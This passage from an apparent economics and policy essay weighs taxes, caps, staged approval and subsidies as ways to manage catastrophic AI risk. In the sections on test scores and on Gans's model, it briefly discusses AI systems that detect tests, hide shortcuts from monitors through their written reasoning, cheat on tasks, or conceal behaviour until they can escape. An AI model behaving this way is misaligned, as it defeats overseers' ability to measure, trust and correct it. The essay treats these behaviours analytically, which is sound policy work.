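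Such a tax still differs from a ban if it falls when the developer makes the system safer. Suppose that $2 billion of safety work would cut the risk of the $10 billion project from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million. The tax would fall from $34 billion to $3.4 billion, and the developer could go ahead and keep $4.6 billion. A tax on compute alone would still stop the project, because the safety work would not reduce it.

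The tax may also stop projects that are worth their risk. If customers would gain $40 billion on top of the developer's $10 billion profit, the total benefit exceeds $34 billion of harm, but the developer cannot pay the tax. Growiec and Prettner imagine a planner who counts everyone's gains and, in their baseline, accepts risks of up to 0.28 percent. At $10 million a life, the tax on that risk would be about $9.5 trillion, which no company could pay. To let such projects go ahead, a government would have to reduce the tax to reflect the benefits that developers cannot collect from customers.

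### How large a subsidy the same figures support

At $10 million a life, removing a 1 in 100,000 risk is worth the same $34 billion to Americans. This is the most a government should pay for it, but a far smaller payment may be enough, as with the $50 million of tests in the first example. The size of a sensible subsidy therefore depends mainly on how much safety work costs and how effective it is.

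In slides from August 2025, Jones describes spending $100 billion as straightforward to justify and also raises the idea of taxing AI chips to fund safety research. To be worth its cost, the $100 billion would have to lower the risk of death for each of 340 million people by about 1 in 34,000. If raising each dollar in taxes costs society an extra 30 cents, as in the earlier examples, the reduction would have to be about 1 in 26,000. Without that extra cost, a $10 million research grant would need to lower the risk by only 1 in 340 million.

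Jones's baseline assumptions do not support a large subsidy. If spending a year's GDP lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent, each person receives $25,000 of protection for $85,000. Even the first dollar, which does the most good in the model, prevents only about 41 cents of expected harm. If the starting risk were about 2.5 percent, the first dollar would just pay for itself. At 5 percent, it would prevent about $2 of harm, and further spending would be worthwhile until the total reached roughly a year's GDP, if we ignore that each further cut in consumption hurts more.

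A small change in the assumed risk can therefore move the best subsidy from nothing to trillions of dollars. The assumed effectiveness matters just as much, and Jones took it from the middle of a range between 0 and 0.99, not from evidence about safety research. The formula also assumes that returns decline smoothly over trillions of dollars of spending. The first few billion might pay for cheap tests that catch serious faults, in which case they would be worth far more than 41 cents on the dollar. They might also go to methods that fail on more capable systems.

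A national government has another reason to spend too little. Chevalier points out that money spent on preventing extinction protects people everywhere, but the country that spends it pays the whole cost. The United States has about 4 percent of the world's population, so if it counted only the benefits to its own citizens, it would turn down some safety work that is well worth doing for the world. Other countries could also benefit without contributing.

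Lashkari also doubts that safety spending can be separated from AI development, because most proposals for reducing the risk affect how AI is developed. If the most effective safety measure is to wait six months before training a larger model, the main loss is that income and benefits arrive later. A subsidy for reviewers and research would not cover that loss. The government would have to pay the developer for the delay, and would need to know how fast the developer would otherwise have gone.

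## Can catastrophic risk be measured well enough to tax?

Nobody can measure the risk of an AI catastrophe directly, so a government would have to tax something measurable that tends to rise and fall with it. The easiest quantities to check, such as computing power and revenue, can be the same for a careful developer and a careless one. Safety test scores reflect care better, but developers can train systems to pass the tests, and some systems show signs of detecting when they are being tested. A rough tax may still be better than none, as long as the rate is not far too high and developers do not respond by switching to something more dangerous.

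### What a government could tax

A tax base is the measured quantity that a government taxes. Faivre and Cen argue that the government must be able to verify the base from records. For a corrective tax, the base should also be close to the harmful activity, and the taxpayer must be able to reduce it. These requirements conflict for catastrophic risk, because the quantities closest to the harm are the hardest to verify. Faivre and Cen call capability, probability and expected harm "inherently speculative".

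| Tax base | Link to catastrophic risk | How a developer could pay less without being safer |
|---|---|---|
| Realized harm | Exact, but known only afterwards | Dispute which system caused the harm, or go bankrupt |
| Assessed risk | Close, if the assessors are right | Withhold evidence, or choose lenient assessors |
| Safety test scores | Partial, because tests cover only some dangers | Train the system to pass the tests |
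| Training compute | Loose, because it follows capability more than care | Stay just below a threshold, or add capability after training |
| Chips | Looser, because many chips do harmless work | Buy chips before the tax starts, or rent untaxed ones |
| Tokens | Weak, because it misses training | Keep the most powerful models for internal use |
| Revenue | Weak, because it follows sales | Delay sales, or move revenue to an affiliated company |

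Assessed risk would be the best tax base if assessors agreed, but the two experts in the earlier example would set tax bills that differ by a factor of 100. The developer also holds most of the evidence, and a tax would give it a reason to stop looking for more.

Training compute is much easier to check. It is a reasonable guide to how capable a system is, but not to how careful its developer is. Faivre and Cen also warn that size thresholds are "brittle". If the tax began at a certain amount of training compute, a developer could stay just below that amount and improve the system in other ways. A tax on chips is also limited because the buyer pays it once, so it doesn't affect how the buyer then uses them.

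Tokens are the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, and AI companies usually charge customers by the token. Faivre and Cen point out that a token tax would not cover the model's development. A company that used a dangerous model only for its own research might owe almost nothing. Faivre and Cen suggest taxing unusually high profits to address the risks of large models, since the companies that earn those profits gain the most from building at that scale. But they concede that such a tax would treat harmful and beneficial uses alike.

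The best tax base also depends on the type of danger. Faivre and Cen favor taxing use when harm grows with use, and taxing production when production itself causes the harm or the harm is hard to reverse. By that logic, a tax aimed at loss of control should fall on training, because a system could escape before the developer sells it. Misuse depends more on how many people have access and how well the safeguards work, so a tax on training alone would miss much of it.

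A government would also have to decide who counts as a developer. Many companies adapt models that others have trained, and a tax on any kind of training could discourage useful adaptation. Faivre and Cen propose relying on companies' own marketing, so that a company advertising AI products would pay tax on all its data-centre activity. This would reduce arguments about definitions, but it would miss a company that trained a dangerous system without announcing it.

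### The AI taxes proposed in 2026

American politicians proposed many taxes on AI in 2026, mostly to share its profits or pay for its effects on workers and local communities. Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) describes them as progressives' plans to spread the wealth of the AI boom. Faivre and Cen report that Virginia approved what appears to be the first US tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use.

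The most detailed proposal is a House bill from Greg Casar, Sara Jacobs and Valerie Foushee. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) explains that large AI companies would pay 2 percent of the value of their tokens or 3 percent of their AI revenue, whichever is greater. These rates would rise if unemployment exceeded 5 percent. A developer's tax could therefore go up in a recession even if its systems had become safer.

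Under this bill, a company with $50 billion of AI revenue would owe at least $1.5 billion. If each life is valued at $10 million, that equals the expected harm from a risk of about 1 in 2.3 million that everyone in the US is killed. The company would owe the same amount if its actual risk were a hundred times higher.

*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists taxes on data centres, chips, data, AI products and automation, along with general tax reforms. None of the 34 proposals mentions safety or catastrophic risk in its title. The paper's stated aims include raising revenue, discouraging layoffs and speculative investment, and checking corporate power. Several of these taxes could still help a government set up a risk tax. A government that already taxed tokens or cloud computing would have the records and staff to charge different rates for different systems, but it would still need a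 way to tell which systems were more dangerous.

### Test scores as a tax base

Safety tests are one way to measure risk. Faivre and Cen consider lower taxes for companies whose systems do well on public benchmarks, which would reward care, as a compute tax does not. They caution that a company might pass the tests without reducing the underlying risk much.

Suppose a government tested how often AI agents cheat on tasks and charged developers $10 million for each percentage point. A developer whose system cheated in 1 percent of runs would owe $10 million, and one whose system cheated in 60 percent would owe $600 million. This would give developers a strong reason to reduce cheating. But if the first system were much more capable, it could do more damage when it misbehaved, so its developer might owe less for a more dangerous system. A better tax would combine the cheating rate with a measure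 of what the system can do.

A low score is also harder to interpret if a system can recognize when it is being tested. A system that behaves well only during tests could earn its developer a low tax bill and still be dangerous in ordinary use. A tax collector would need to know whether the system behaves the same way when it does not suspect a test, which the score alone cannot show.

A tax could also encourage developers to hide misbehaviour from their own monitors. Suppose a system takes improper shortcuts in 30 percent of tasks and discusses them in its written reasoning in 20 percent, and the government taxes only the shortcuts that the system discusses. The developer could train the system to discuss them in only 5 percent of tasks, which would cut the tax bill by three-quarters. The system would be no safer, because it would still take shortcuts in 30 percent of tasks, and the developer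 would find it harder to monitor.

Secret tests that change often would be harder to game, but they would still measure rare failures poorly. If a system passes all *n* independent tests, a standard statistical rule gives 95 percent confidence only that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 would therefore take about 300,000 tests without a failure, and those tests would have to resemble the situations in which a catastrophe could begin. Test scores are better suited to ranking systems by common misbehaviour than to calculating the expected harm from a catastrophe.

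### What happens when developers disagree with the regulator

A tax could fail even if a government could measure harm perfectly once it happened, because developers might expect less harm than the government does. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) builds a model around this disagreement and notes that it exists even among AI pioneers. Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak openly about the dangers, while Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton have dismissed such concerns as overblown.

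The model has one developer, *N* households and two periods. In the first period, the developer can release a system to everyone or test it on a limited number of users. In the second, it decides whether to release or withdraw the system based on what it has learned. Each user gets a benefit worth *v*, and the developer charges that amount. Each user also causes harm of φ² to every household, but nobody knows φ in advance. The developer may be harmed too, though no more than one household is. The term χ is 1 if the developer is harmed and 0 if it isn't.

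If E_s is the harm per household that society expects, society's expected gain from one more user is

*v* − (*N* + χ) × E_s

Now suppose the government charges an ex post tax, meaning one on harm that has already happened, equal to all the harm that households suffer. If the developer expects harm of E_d per household, its own expected gain is

*v* − (*N* + χ) × E_d

The two expressions are identical when the developer and society expect the same harm. The developer's best choices are then also the best for society, including how many people to test the system on. The tax achieves the first best even though nobody knows beforehand how harmful the system will be.

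A developer that expects less harm than society does will overestimate the gain from each user by (*N* + χ) × (E_s − E_d). In a hypothetical example, each user gets a benefit of $100, and the developer does not suffer from the harm itself. The regulator sees a 50 percent chance that each user causes a total of $300 of harm, and otherwise none, so it expects $150 of harm per user. The developer puts the chance of harm at only 10 percent, so it expects to pay $30 in tax per user. It releases the system to everyone immediately, although the regulator expects society to lose $50 per user.

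The regulator could charge five times the actual harm, which would raise the developer's expected bill to $150. But the regulator would need to know how optimistic the developer was, and the higher bill would be even harder to collect after a catastrophe. A developer that saw no risk would ignore the tax whatever the rate.

### Charging for expected harm

An ex ante tax, charged on expected harm before it happens, solves part of the problem. If the regulator charges $150 per user in advance, the developer has to account for the bill even if it assumes the harm will never occur. It would lose $50 per user by releasing the system to everyone, so it runs a test first. If the test succeeds in revealing whether the system is harmful, the regulator charges nothing for a safe system and $300 per user for a harmful one, and the developer makes the right decision in either case.

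But the developer still chooses the wrong size of test. In the model, a test on μ users produces useful information with probability (μ/κ)^α, where κ is the number of users needed to guarantee it. Because α is less than 1, each additional user raises that probability by less than the one before. A larger test also exposes more people to a system that may be harmful.

The reward for testing is the chance to release a safe system later. The regulator sees a 50 percent chance of gaining $100 per potential user, for an expected reward of $50, while the developer sees a 90 percent chance, for an expected reward of $90. If α is one half, the best sample size is proportional to the square of the expected reward, so the developer wants to test on 3.24 times as many people as the regulator does, unless the smaller sample already guarantees a result.

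Guerreiro and colleagues derive a corrected tax that fixes this. If both periods count equally, the regulator must add a charge equal to the difference between the two expected rewards ($40 per potential user) multiplied by the probability that the test works. This charge depends on the developer's private opinion of its own system, so a developer asked for that opinion would claim to agree with the regulator to avoid the charge. A second correction covers the developer's own exposure to the harm, but it is tiny because the developer suffers no more than any one of the *N* households.

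The tax therefore fails in fewer cases than the paper's main conclusion suggests. In the second period, a tax can lead every developer to the right decision, because the regulator can charge nothing for a beneficial system and tax away the full price of a harmful one. In the first period, a single rate per user cannot lead developers with different hidden beliefs to each choose the right sample size. That error matters a great deal if the test itself could cause a catastrophe, but little if testing is nearly harmless.

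### Testing and approval in stages

Guerreiro and colleagues propose that the regulator directly limit the number of testers to the level that is best for society, then approve or withdraw the system based on the results. Because every developer in the model is at least as optimistic as the regulator, each wants at least that many testers and will test up to the limit. The regulator therefore doesn't need to know what any developer believes.

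More than 50 financial regulators already let companies try out products on limited numbers of customers. Guerreiro and colleagues also cite Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, as an example of an AI developer limiting a release to learn about the risks. They acknowledge that a tax could copy staged approval by taking all of a developer's revenue unless the developer chose the permitted sample size, but such a tax would effectively be a permit system.

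Staged approval also works when developers cannot pay for all the harm they cause. If the tax cannot exceed a developer's revenue, an ex post tax fails even when everyone agrees about the risk. A tax charged in advance still leads to the right second-period decision but allows too large a test. Limiting the number of testers avoids both problems.

The regulator still has to judge the risk well, because the model measures welfare by the regulator's beliefs. A regulator that is too pessimistic will block systems that would have done more good than harm. Guerreiro and colleagues say that ex post taxes work well when developers know much more than the regulator and mostly agree with it, and the government can enforce payment for damage.

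The model also fits some AI catastrophes better than others, because it assumes that harm grows with the number of users and that the developer can withdraw the system. A limited release could reveal, before millions of people have access, that a system helps users carry out cyberattacks. But a system that escaped during testing could do as much damage with a thousand users as with a million. Approval would have to begin before or during training to address that danger.

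Another proposal, from Andrei and Garlappi (2025) in *The Quiet Hand of Regulation*, is meant to keep price incentives without asking anyone what they believe. Each company's payments would depend on how far its actions differ from the market average and on outcomes that everyone can observe. Andrei and Garlappi find that these payments can lead to efficient choices even when beliefs differ. This could suit frequent harms such as fraud. It is less promising for a catastrophe, because the outcome that determines the payments might happen only once, and by then it would be too late to collect them.

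### A model in which the tax works

The economist Joshua Gans reaches a more favorable conclusion about taxes. Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, models two competing technologies, either of which may turn out to be harmful. Everyone starts with the same estimate of the probability of harm, μ, and learns more as businesses use the technologies. If a share *I* of the economy uses one of them without any sign of harm, the probability that it is harmful falls to

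μ(1 − *I*) / [μ(1 − *I*) + 1 − μ]

If the probability of harm starts at 40 percent, safe use by half the economy lowers it to 25 percent. If the possible harm is $100, the tax falls from $40 to $25. Gans finds that charging providers this expected harm leads to the best choices about use and research, given an assumption about how research effort turns into progress.

Guerreiro and colleagues say their result differs from Gans's because developers in their model have private beliefs. Timing also matters, because Gans applies the tax after the first period of use has produced its evidence, so the tax never has to control how much testing is done. In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, a tax at that stage can also get the release decision right. The main disagreement is whether a tax can manage the period when society is still learning.

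Gans's rule for updating the probability may understate the risk from AI. It treats a period without visible harm as evidence of safety, which is reasonable if the danger would show up in ordinary use. But years of safe chatbot use are much weaker evidence about a more capable system that could hide its behaviour until it had a chance to escape.

The tax works less well if the government can charge only for harm that it has already proved. Suppose technology A is worth $200 to a business and does $150 of harm, while technology B is worth $100 and has a 40 percent chance of doing $150 of harm. The net benefit to society is $50 from A and, on average, $40 from B. But if the government taxes A for the full $150 and leaves B untaxed, the business keeps $50 from A and $100 from B, so it chooses B. Gans finds that the best tax on the proven harm is then lower than the harm. An AI tax that charged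 for failed safety tests but not for missing ones would similarly reward developers for leaving systems untested.

Gans also finds that taxing a technology's proven harm is never worse than banning the technology, because businesses can still adopt it under a tax if it later improves enough to justify the harm. But Gans assumes that the harm is at most twice the value of a single step of technical progress. A catastrophe would do far more harm than that, and a tax set to match it would usually stop the technology just as a ban would.

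### Different rates for different uses

A single tax rate also fails when the same system is much more dangerous in some uses than in others. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy whose sectors can adopt a risky new technology while society learns how dangerous it is. In this model, adoption should be gradual. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster technical progress can be a reason to adopt it more slowly.

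In this model, taxes that differ by sector can produce the best pattern of adoption, but a uniform tax generally cannot. For example, suppose that an AI system is worth $50 per use to both a call centre and a biology laboratory, and that the expected harm per use is $5 in the call centre and $500 in the laboratory. A uniform tax below $50 stops neither, and one above $50 stops both. Separate taxes of $5 and $500 would stop the laboratory from using the system but not the call centre.

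Acemoglu and Lensman find that if the government cannot set a separate tax rate for each sector, it may help to ban the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk is low enough. The government then needs to know which sectors are most dangerous, but not the exact harm in each. Such a ban is easier to enforce for sales to laboratories than for a general chatbot, whose users can lie about what they are doing.

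Kang (2026) reaches a related result for a regulator that does not know whether the people who most want a product also do the most harm with it. If the regulator wants to avoid the worst possible outcome, the best policy is a cap on quantity. A uniform tax can be best if the regulator knows whether demand and harm tend to rise together or move in opposite directions. The heaviest users of AI may be ordinary businesses or criminals running large automated attacks, so a regulator may not know even this.

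### Prices or quantities

A government that can measure AI development but does not know how profitable it is can either set a price and let developers choose the quantity, or set the quantity itself. The economist Martin Weitzman worked out which is better in a 1974 paper, *Prices vs. Quantities*. Applied to a harmful activity, the expected advantage of a tax over a fixed limit is

Δ = σ² × (*c* − *b*) / (2*c*²)

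Here *c* is how steeply the developer's gain from another unit falls as it builds more, and *b* is how steeply the harm from another unit rises. σ² is the variance of the uncertain part of the developer's gain. The tax is better if Δ is positive, which happens when *c* is larger than *b*.

Suppose the next unit of AI is worth 20 − 2*q* to the developer on average, where *q* is the amount it has already built. The actual value may be 4 higher or 4 lower, and the government cannot tell which. Suppose first that every unit does harm of 8, so *b* is 0. With a tax of 8, the developer builds 8 units when the value is high and 4 when it is low, which is what a fully informed planner would want. A fixed limit of 6 is too low in the first case and too high in the second, and the expected loss is 4.

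Now suppose that the next unit does harm of 6*q, so each unit is more dangerous than the last. The best amounts are 3 units when profits are high and 2 when they are low. A tax of 15, the best one based on the average, leads the developer to build 4.5 units when profits are high and 0.5 when they are low. A limit of 2.5 units is never off by more than half a unit, and expected welfare is 8 higher than under the tax.

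The case for a limit over a tax is stronger when harm rises steeply near a known threshold. If systems are fairly safe up to some level of capability but can escape human control beyond it, a tax that is slightly too low could let developers exceed that level. A limit set below it would still apply however profitable it became to go further.

The case for a limit is weaker if nobody knows where the threshold is. Suppose it is equally likely to lie anywhere between 2 and 8 units, and crossing it would cost *H*. Each additional unit in that range adds the same expected harm, *H*/6. The curve that would jump at a known threshold is therefore flat across the range, and Weitzman's rule favors a tax there. With *H* in the trillions, though, the tax would probably be high enough to stop development near the bottom of the range, much as a cautious limit would.

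Both policies also depend on measuring the right quantity. Under a limit on training compute, capability can still rise if developers find ways to get more from the same compute. Weitzman's rule compares a price and a limit on the same measured quantity, so it does not correct for a poor measure.

### Why a rough tax may beat no tax

A tax rate of zero is also an estimate, and for a dangerous activity it is certainly too low. The earlier flat-tax example, where the correct rate is 8 per unit, shows how much room there is for error.

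| Tax per unit | Units built | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 20 |
| 4 | 8 | 32 |
| 8 | 6 | 36 |
| 12 | 4 | 32 |
| 16 | 2 | 20 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 |

If every unit of the taxed activity does the same harm, and the developer's gain from each additional unit falls at a steady rate, half the correct tax achieves three-quarters of the possible gain. This is because the first units the tax discourages are worth least compared with their harm. Any rate below twice the correct one is better than no tax, which is why a government does not need a precise estimate.

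It also suggests starting near the low end of the credible estimates. For the two experts who disagreed a hundredfold, that means a tax of $3.4 billion, which is unlikely to be far too high but may be only a hundredth of the correct amount. A developer expecting $10 billion in profit from a project would pay the tax and go ahead, even if the project's expected harm were $340 billion. Faivre and Cen note that a deliberately low tax would at least raise revenue, which the government could spend on better measurement.

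This reply is much weaker if the tax base is wrong. A tax on tokens makes serving customers less profitable, so a developer might move some compute to capability research. If that research is more dangerous, a small tax on tokens could increase the total risk. The tax would also reduce the future sales that make the research worthwhile, so the overall effect is uncertain. A low tax on the compute that developers use for their largest training runs would be less likely to backfire, though on its own it would not reward a developer for making those runs safer.

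## Can safety effort be measured well enough to subsidize?

A government that subsidizes safety has to measure safety work, though it doesn't have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. Spending on that work is fairly easy to check, because companies keep payrolls, invoices and computer logs. But spending is a poor measure of how well reviewers and AI monitors do their jobs, and many of the same people, chips and models also make AI systems more capable. An outsider can get a better measure by planting faults and counting how many the developer's oversight catches, though this covers only the kinds of faults the outsider thinks to plant.

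### Inputs, outputs and outcomes

A safety subsidy can pay for inputs, outputs or outcomes. Inputs are what a developer uses, such as reviewers' hours, researchers' salaries and the compute that runs its monitors. Outputs are the oversight these inputs produce, such as the share of a system's actions that monitors check. The outcome is a lower risk of catastrophe.

| What the government pays for | Main evidence | How a developer could earn more without being safer |
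|---|---|---|
| Reviewer hours (input) | Payroll and time records | Hire more reviewers and train them less |
| Safety salaries (input) | Payroll | Change employees' job titles |
| Oversight compute (input) | Chip logs | Run larger monitors than the job needs |
| Share of actions monitored (output) | Monitoring logs | Use a cheap monitor that misses most faults |
| Real faults found (output) | Incident records | Build a system with more faults |
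| Planted faults caught (output) | Tests run by an outsider | Tune the monitors to the planted faults |
| Lower risk (outcome) | Expert estimates | Exaggerate the risk at the start |

Inputs such as salaries are the simplest part of safety effort to subsidize. A short LessWrong post, *Tax incentives for AI safety*, suggests letting a company deduct an extra 50 percent of a safety researcher's salary from its taxable profit. At the US federal rate of 21 percent, the extra deduction on a $400,000 salary would save the company $42,000. A tax office could check the salary without knowing anything about AI, but would find it harder to check that the employee worked on safety. The company would save the same amount whether or not the research succeeded. The post's author saw more problems than benefits in the idea and did not think it promising.

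Paying for outcomes would let developers find the cheapest way to reduce risk, but it requires the same estimates as a risk tax. If a safety project halved a system's risk, the two experts who disagreed a hundredfold would value the project at $1.7 billion and $170 billion. A tax always gives developers an incentive to understate risk, while this subsidy would give them an incentive to overstate it before the project and understate it afterwards.

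Paying for outputs avoids some of these problems, but if the government paid for every real fault that reviewers found, a developer with a worse system would earn more. Paying only for faults that an auditor had planted would avoid this, because the auditor controls how many there are to find.

### What an auditor could check

For human review, an auditor could compare payroll with logs from the reviewers' software. The logs can show which outputs each person opened, for how long, and what they decided, but not whether the person was paying attention. The auditor could also give some of the same outputs to a second group of reviewers and see how often the two groups agree.

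Planted faults provide a more direct test. If reviewers catch 45 out of 50, the auditor can be about 95 percent confident that they catch between 79 and 96 percent of faults of that kind. The auditor also has to count false alarms, because a reviewer who flagged everything would catch all 50.

AI-assisted review produces more detailed records. Logs can show how much text a monitor read, which chips it ran on and what share of the system's actions it covered. An auditor could rerun a random sample of jobs to confirm that they were monitoring. If 2 percent of the jobs were not monitoring, a sample of 150 would include at least one of them about 95 percent of the time. A few large jobs can use most of the compute, though, so the auditor should give larger jobs a greater chance of selection.

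Rerunning a job shows what it did, but not always its purpose. Suppose a developer spends $100 million training a model to find bugs in code. The model can check an AI agent's work for sabotage. It can also score practice attempts by the developer's next system, which learns from the scores and improves at programming. The same model on the same chips can therefore serve both oversight and capability research.

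If the developer uses this model for monitoring 30 percent of the time, a 25 percent subsidy could pay three different amounts towards the training cost:

- $25 million, if the whole cost counts because monitoring needs the model
- $7.5 million, if the cost counts in proportion to use
- nothing, if the developer would have trained the model for its research anyway

The last rule comes closest to measuring how much oversight added to the developer's costs, but it depends on what the developer would have done without the subsidy, which no log records.

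The price of compute is also debatable when the developer owns the chips. Suppose a chip costs $2 an hour to own and run but would rent for $4. A 25 percent subsidy based on the rental price would pay $1 an hour, which is half of the developer's cost. The rental price may be the right one if chips are scarce, because monitoring uses chip time that the developer could have sold to a customer.

### Reviewer hours and reviewer accuracy

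In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed what happens when an employer wants two tasks done but can measure only one. If both tasks draw on the same time or attention, paying for the measured one leads the employee to do less of the other. For example, a school that pays teachers for their pupils' test scores may get less teaching of anything the tests leave out. The best payment for the measured task is therefore lower than if it were the employee's only task, and it can be zero.

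Reviewer hours are easy to measure, but reviewer accuracy is not. In an invented example, a developer chooses *h*, the amount of review, and *a*, the effort it puts into accuracy by training reviewers and giving them time for difficult cases. Reviewers catch *h* × *a* faults. Because customers value safety, the developer gains 9 from each unit of *h* or *a*. Its total cost is (*h*² + *a*² + *ha*)/2. The *ha* term means that more of one makes the other more expensive, perhaps because the same managers hire and train the reviewers.

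The government can count only hours, so it pays *s* for each unit of *h*. The developer keeps adding hours and accuracy until another unit of each costs as much as it brings in:

*h* + *a*/2 = 9 + *s*

*a* + *h*/2 = 9

| Payment per unit of hours | Hours | Accuracy | Faults caught | Cost to the government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 | 36 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 8 | 5 | 40 | 12 |
| 3 | 10 | 4 | 40 | 30 |
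| 4.5 | 12 | 3 | 36 | 54 |
| 6 | 14 | 2 | 28 | 84 |

A small payment helps here, because the extra hours more than make up for the lower accuracy. With a payment of 6, the government spends 84 and the reviewers catch fewer faults than they would with no subsidy. But a government that looked only at hours would think the policy was working, since hours more than double.

The result is worse if the two tasks compete for the same hours. Suppose a team has ten hours, doesn't mind how it uses them, and splits them equally between reading more outputs and reading them carefully. If the number of faults it catches is the product of the hours spent on each task, it catches 5 × 5 = 25. Even a tiny payment for reading more outputs gives the team a reason to spend all ten hours doing so, and it then catches none. Holmström and Milgrom show that a fixed payment, unrelated to the measured task, can be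 best in this case.

The government does much better if it can measure accuracy too. In the example with the table, paying 3 per unit of hours and 3 per unit of accuracy leads the developer to choose 8 of each. Its reviewers then catch 64 faults, and the government pays 48. Using planted faults to test accuracy is therefore worth paying for, even if the tests are expensive.

However, planted faults measure accuracy only on similar faults. Once money depends on the test, a developer has less reason to look for unfamiliar faults, so the multitask problem returns. As with other safety tests, keeping the contents secret and changing them often would help. But the most dangerous behaviour, such as a capable system hiding what it is trying to do, is also the hardest to imitate.

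Holmström and Milgrom also considered giving the two kinds of task to different people, so that strong incentives for one don't draw effort away from the other. A government could similarly pay for routine monitoring based on test results and give separate teams fixed grants for open-ended safety research.

### A proposed 25 percent credit

The most specific American proposal for such a subsidy pays for inputs. *AI Security Tax Incentive*, a memo from the policy advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes a 25 percent tax credit for spending on AI security research and responsible development. To qualify, a developer would have to spend more on this work than it did the previous year, publish its findings (redacted where security requires), and maintain a public Responsible Scaling Policy, which explains how it will assess and control risks. The Treasury and the Internal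 Revenue Service would run the credit, which would expire after ten years unless Congress renewed it.

Haykel's *AI Security Tax Incentives* leaves the size of its proposed credit unclear. Its example is an invented company, Matrix, that earns $1 billion before tax and spends $40 million on qualifying research. Haykel takes 25 percent of that spending, $10 million, and describes it as income that Matrix would not pay tax on. At a 21 percent tax rate, this would save Matrix $2.1 million, or about 5 percent of its research spending. An ordinary tax credit would cut its tax bill by the full $10 million. Haykel offers the exemption as one possible form of the credit, and suggests that companies making losses could receive a refund or sell their credits.

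The condition on past spending could also produce strange results. In Haykel's example, the 25 percent applies to everything Matrix spends, not just the increase. With an ordinary credit, a company that raised its spending from $39 million to $40 million would receive $10 million for an extra $1 million of research. A company that spent a steady $40 million would receive nothing, but if it alternated between $20 million and $60 million, it would collect $15 million every second year for the same total spending. Paying only for spending above a multi-year average would reduce these problems.

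The credit covers eight research areas. The definitions are broad enough to include a lot of ordinary product development:

| Area | Research that qualifies | Ordinary work that might also fit |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Oversight and risk management | Routine legal compliance |
| Security | Protection against attacks and unauthorized access | Protecting trade secrets |
| Safety | Robustness and fail-safe mechanisms | Making a product crash less often |
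| Bias and fairness | Finding and reducing discriminatory outcomes | Improving speech recognition for more accents |
| Alignment | Making systems follow human values | Training a chatbot to give answers that users like |
| Transparency | Interpreting and explaining what systems do | Finding out why a model makes mistakes in arithmetic |
| Data privacy | Methods that preserve privacy | Privacy features for business customers |
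| Human-AI collaboration | Better ways for people and AI to interact | Designing a coding assistant's interface |

Some of the work in the last column is useful to the public, but customers already pay for much of it. Broad definitions also make relabelling easier. The publication rule helps a little because outsiders could judge whether the research was real. However, a published paper doesn't show how much the research cost.

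### Preference training, interpretability and security

Preference training, in which a system learns from people's rankings of its answers, is probably the hardest case. It fits the memo's definition of alignment, but developers also rely on it to make chatbots pleasant to use. As the InstructGPT example showed, customers may prefer the result, so developers have a reason to do the work without a credit. The government could pay only for training on dangerous requests, such as teaching a system to refuse to help with a biological weapon. But one training run can mix these examples with ordinary ones, and someone would have to decide how much of its cost qualifies.

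Interpretability research, which studies a model's internal computations, may improve capabilities as well as safety. Learning how a model represents a false statement might help a researcher build a lie detector, while learning why it loses track of long calculations might help make it better at mathematics. Both projects count as transparency, and the researcher may not know at the start which kind of result to expect. Under the publication rule, competitors would also get any capability improvements.

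Security research is easier to identify, but much of it protects the developer. A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it behaves, and anyone who steals them can run the model without its safeguards. Good security benefits the public, but the weights are also among the developer's most valuable property. A credit makes more sense for protection the developer wouldn't otherwise buy, such as defences against a foreign intelligence service. An auditor would struggle to separate the cost of those defences from the rest of the security budget.

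One way to handle such cases is to judge the work by its results rather than its purpose. A project would qualify if it made systems safer than general progress in AI would have. This requires safety metrics that don't rise just because systems become more capable.

### How closely safety scores follow capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested whether common safety benchmarks meet this requirement. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting improvements in capability as progress on safety. They combined 26 chat models' scores on twelve tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score per model, which accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the models' test results. They then measured how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched their ranking by capability score.

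A correlation of 100 percent means the two rankings are identical, and −100 percent means one is the reverse of the other. A higher safety score always means a safer model.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in oversight research | 88.8% | 91.6% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of moral norms | 82.2% | 81.6% |
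| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science, used in oversight research | 77.7% | 77.2% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% | 34.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text games | −49.9% | −31.6% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% | −66.8% |

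For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another. The first five safety benchmarks in the table were therefore at least as closely tied to capability as an ordinary capability test. A subsidy for higher ETHICS scores would mostly have paid developers for training larger models. Sycophancy got worse as models became more capable, so developers would have needed to do something other than increase capability to reduce it.

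The result can depend on which measure researchers use for the same property. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Across chat models, one common measure, the Brier score, had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy, while another, root mean squared calibration error, had a correlation of only 20.1 percent. A government that used the Brier score to subsidize calibration would have mostly paid for accuracy.

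A high correlation doesn't show that the safety work is worthless. Ren and colleagues criticize oversight research for relying on GPQA and QuALITY, two sets of difficult questions. But an oversight experiment can use these questions to test whether a weaker judge reaches the right answer with a stronger model's help, which is different from testing how well the stronger model answers alone. Ren and colleagues point out that a low correlation doesn't prove a safety test is good either. The models they tested are much weaker than those of 2026, so their exact figures may no longer hold.

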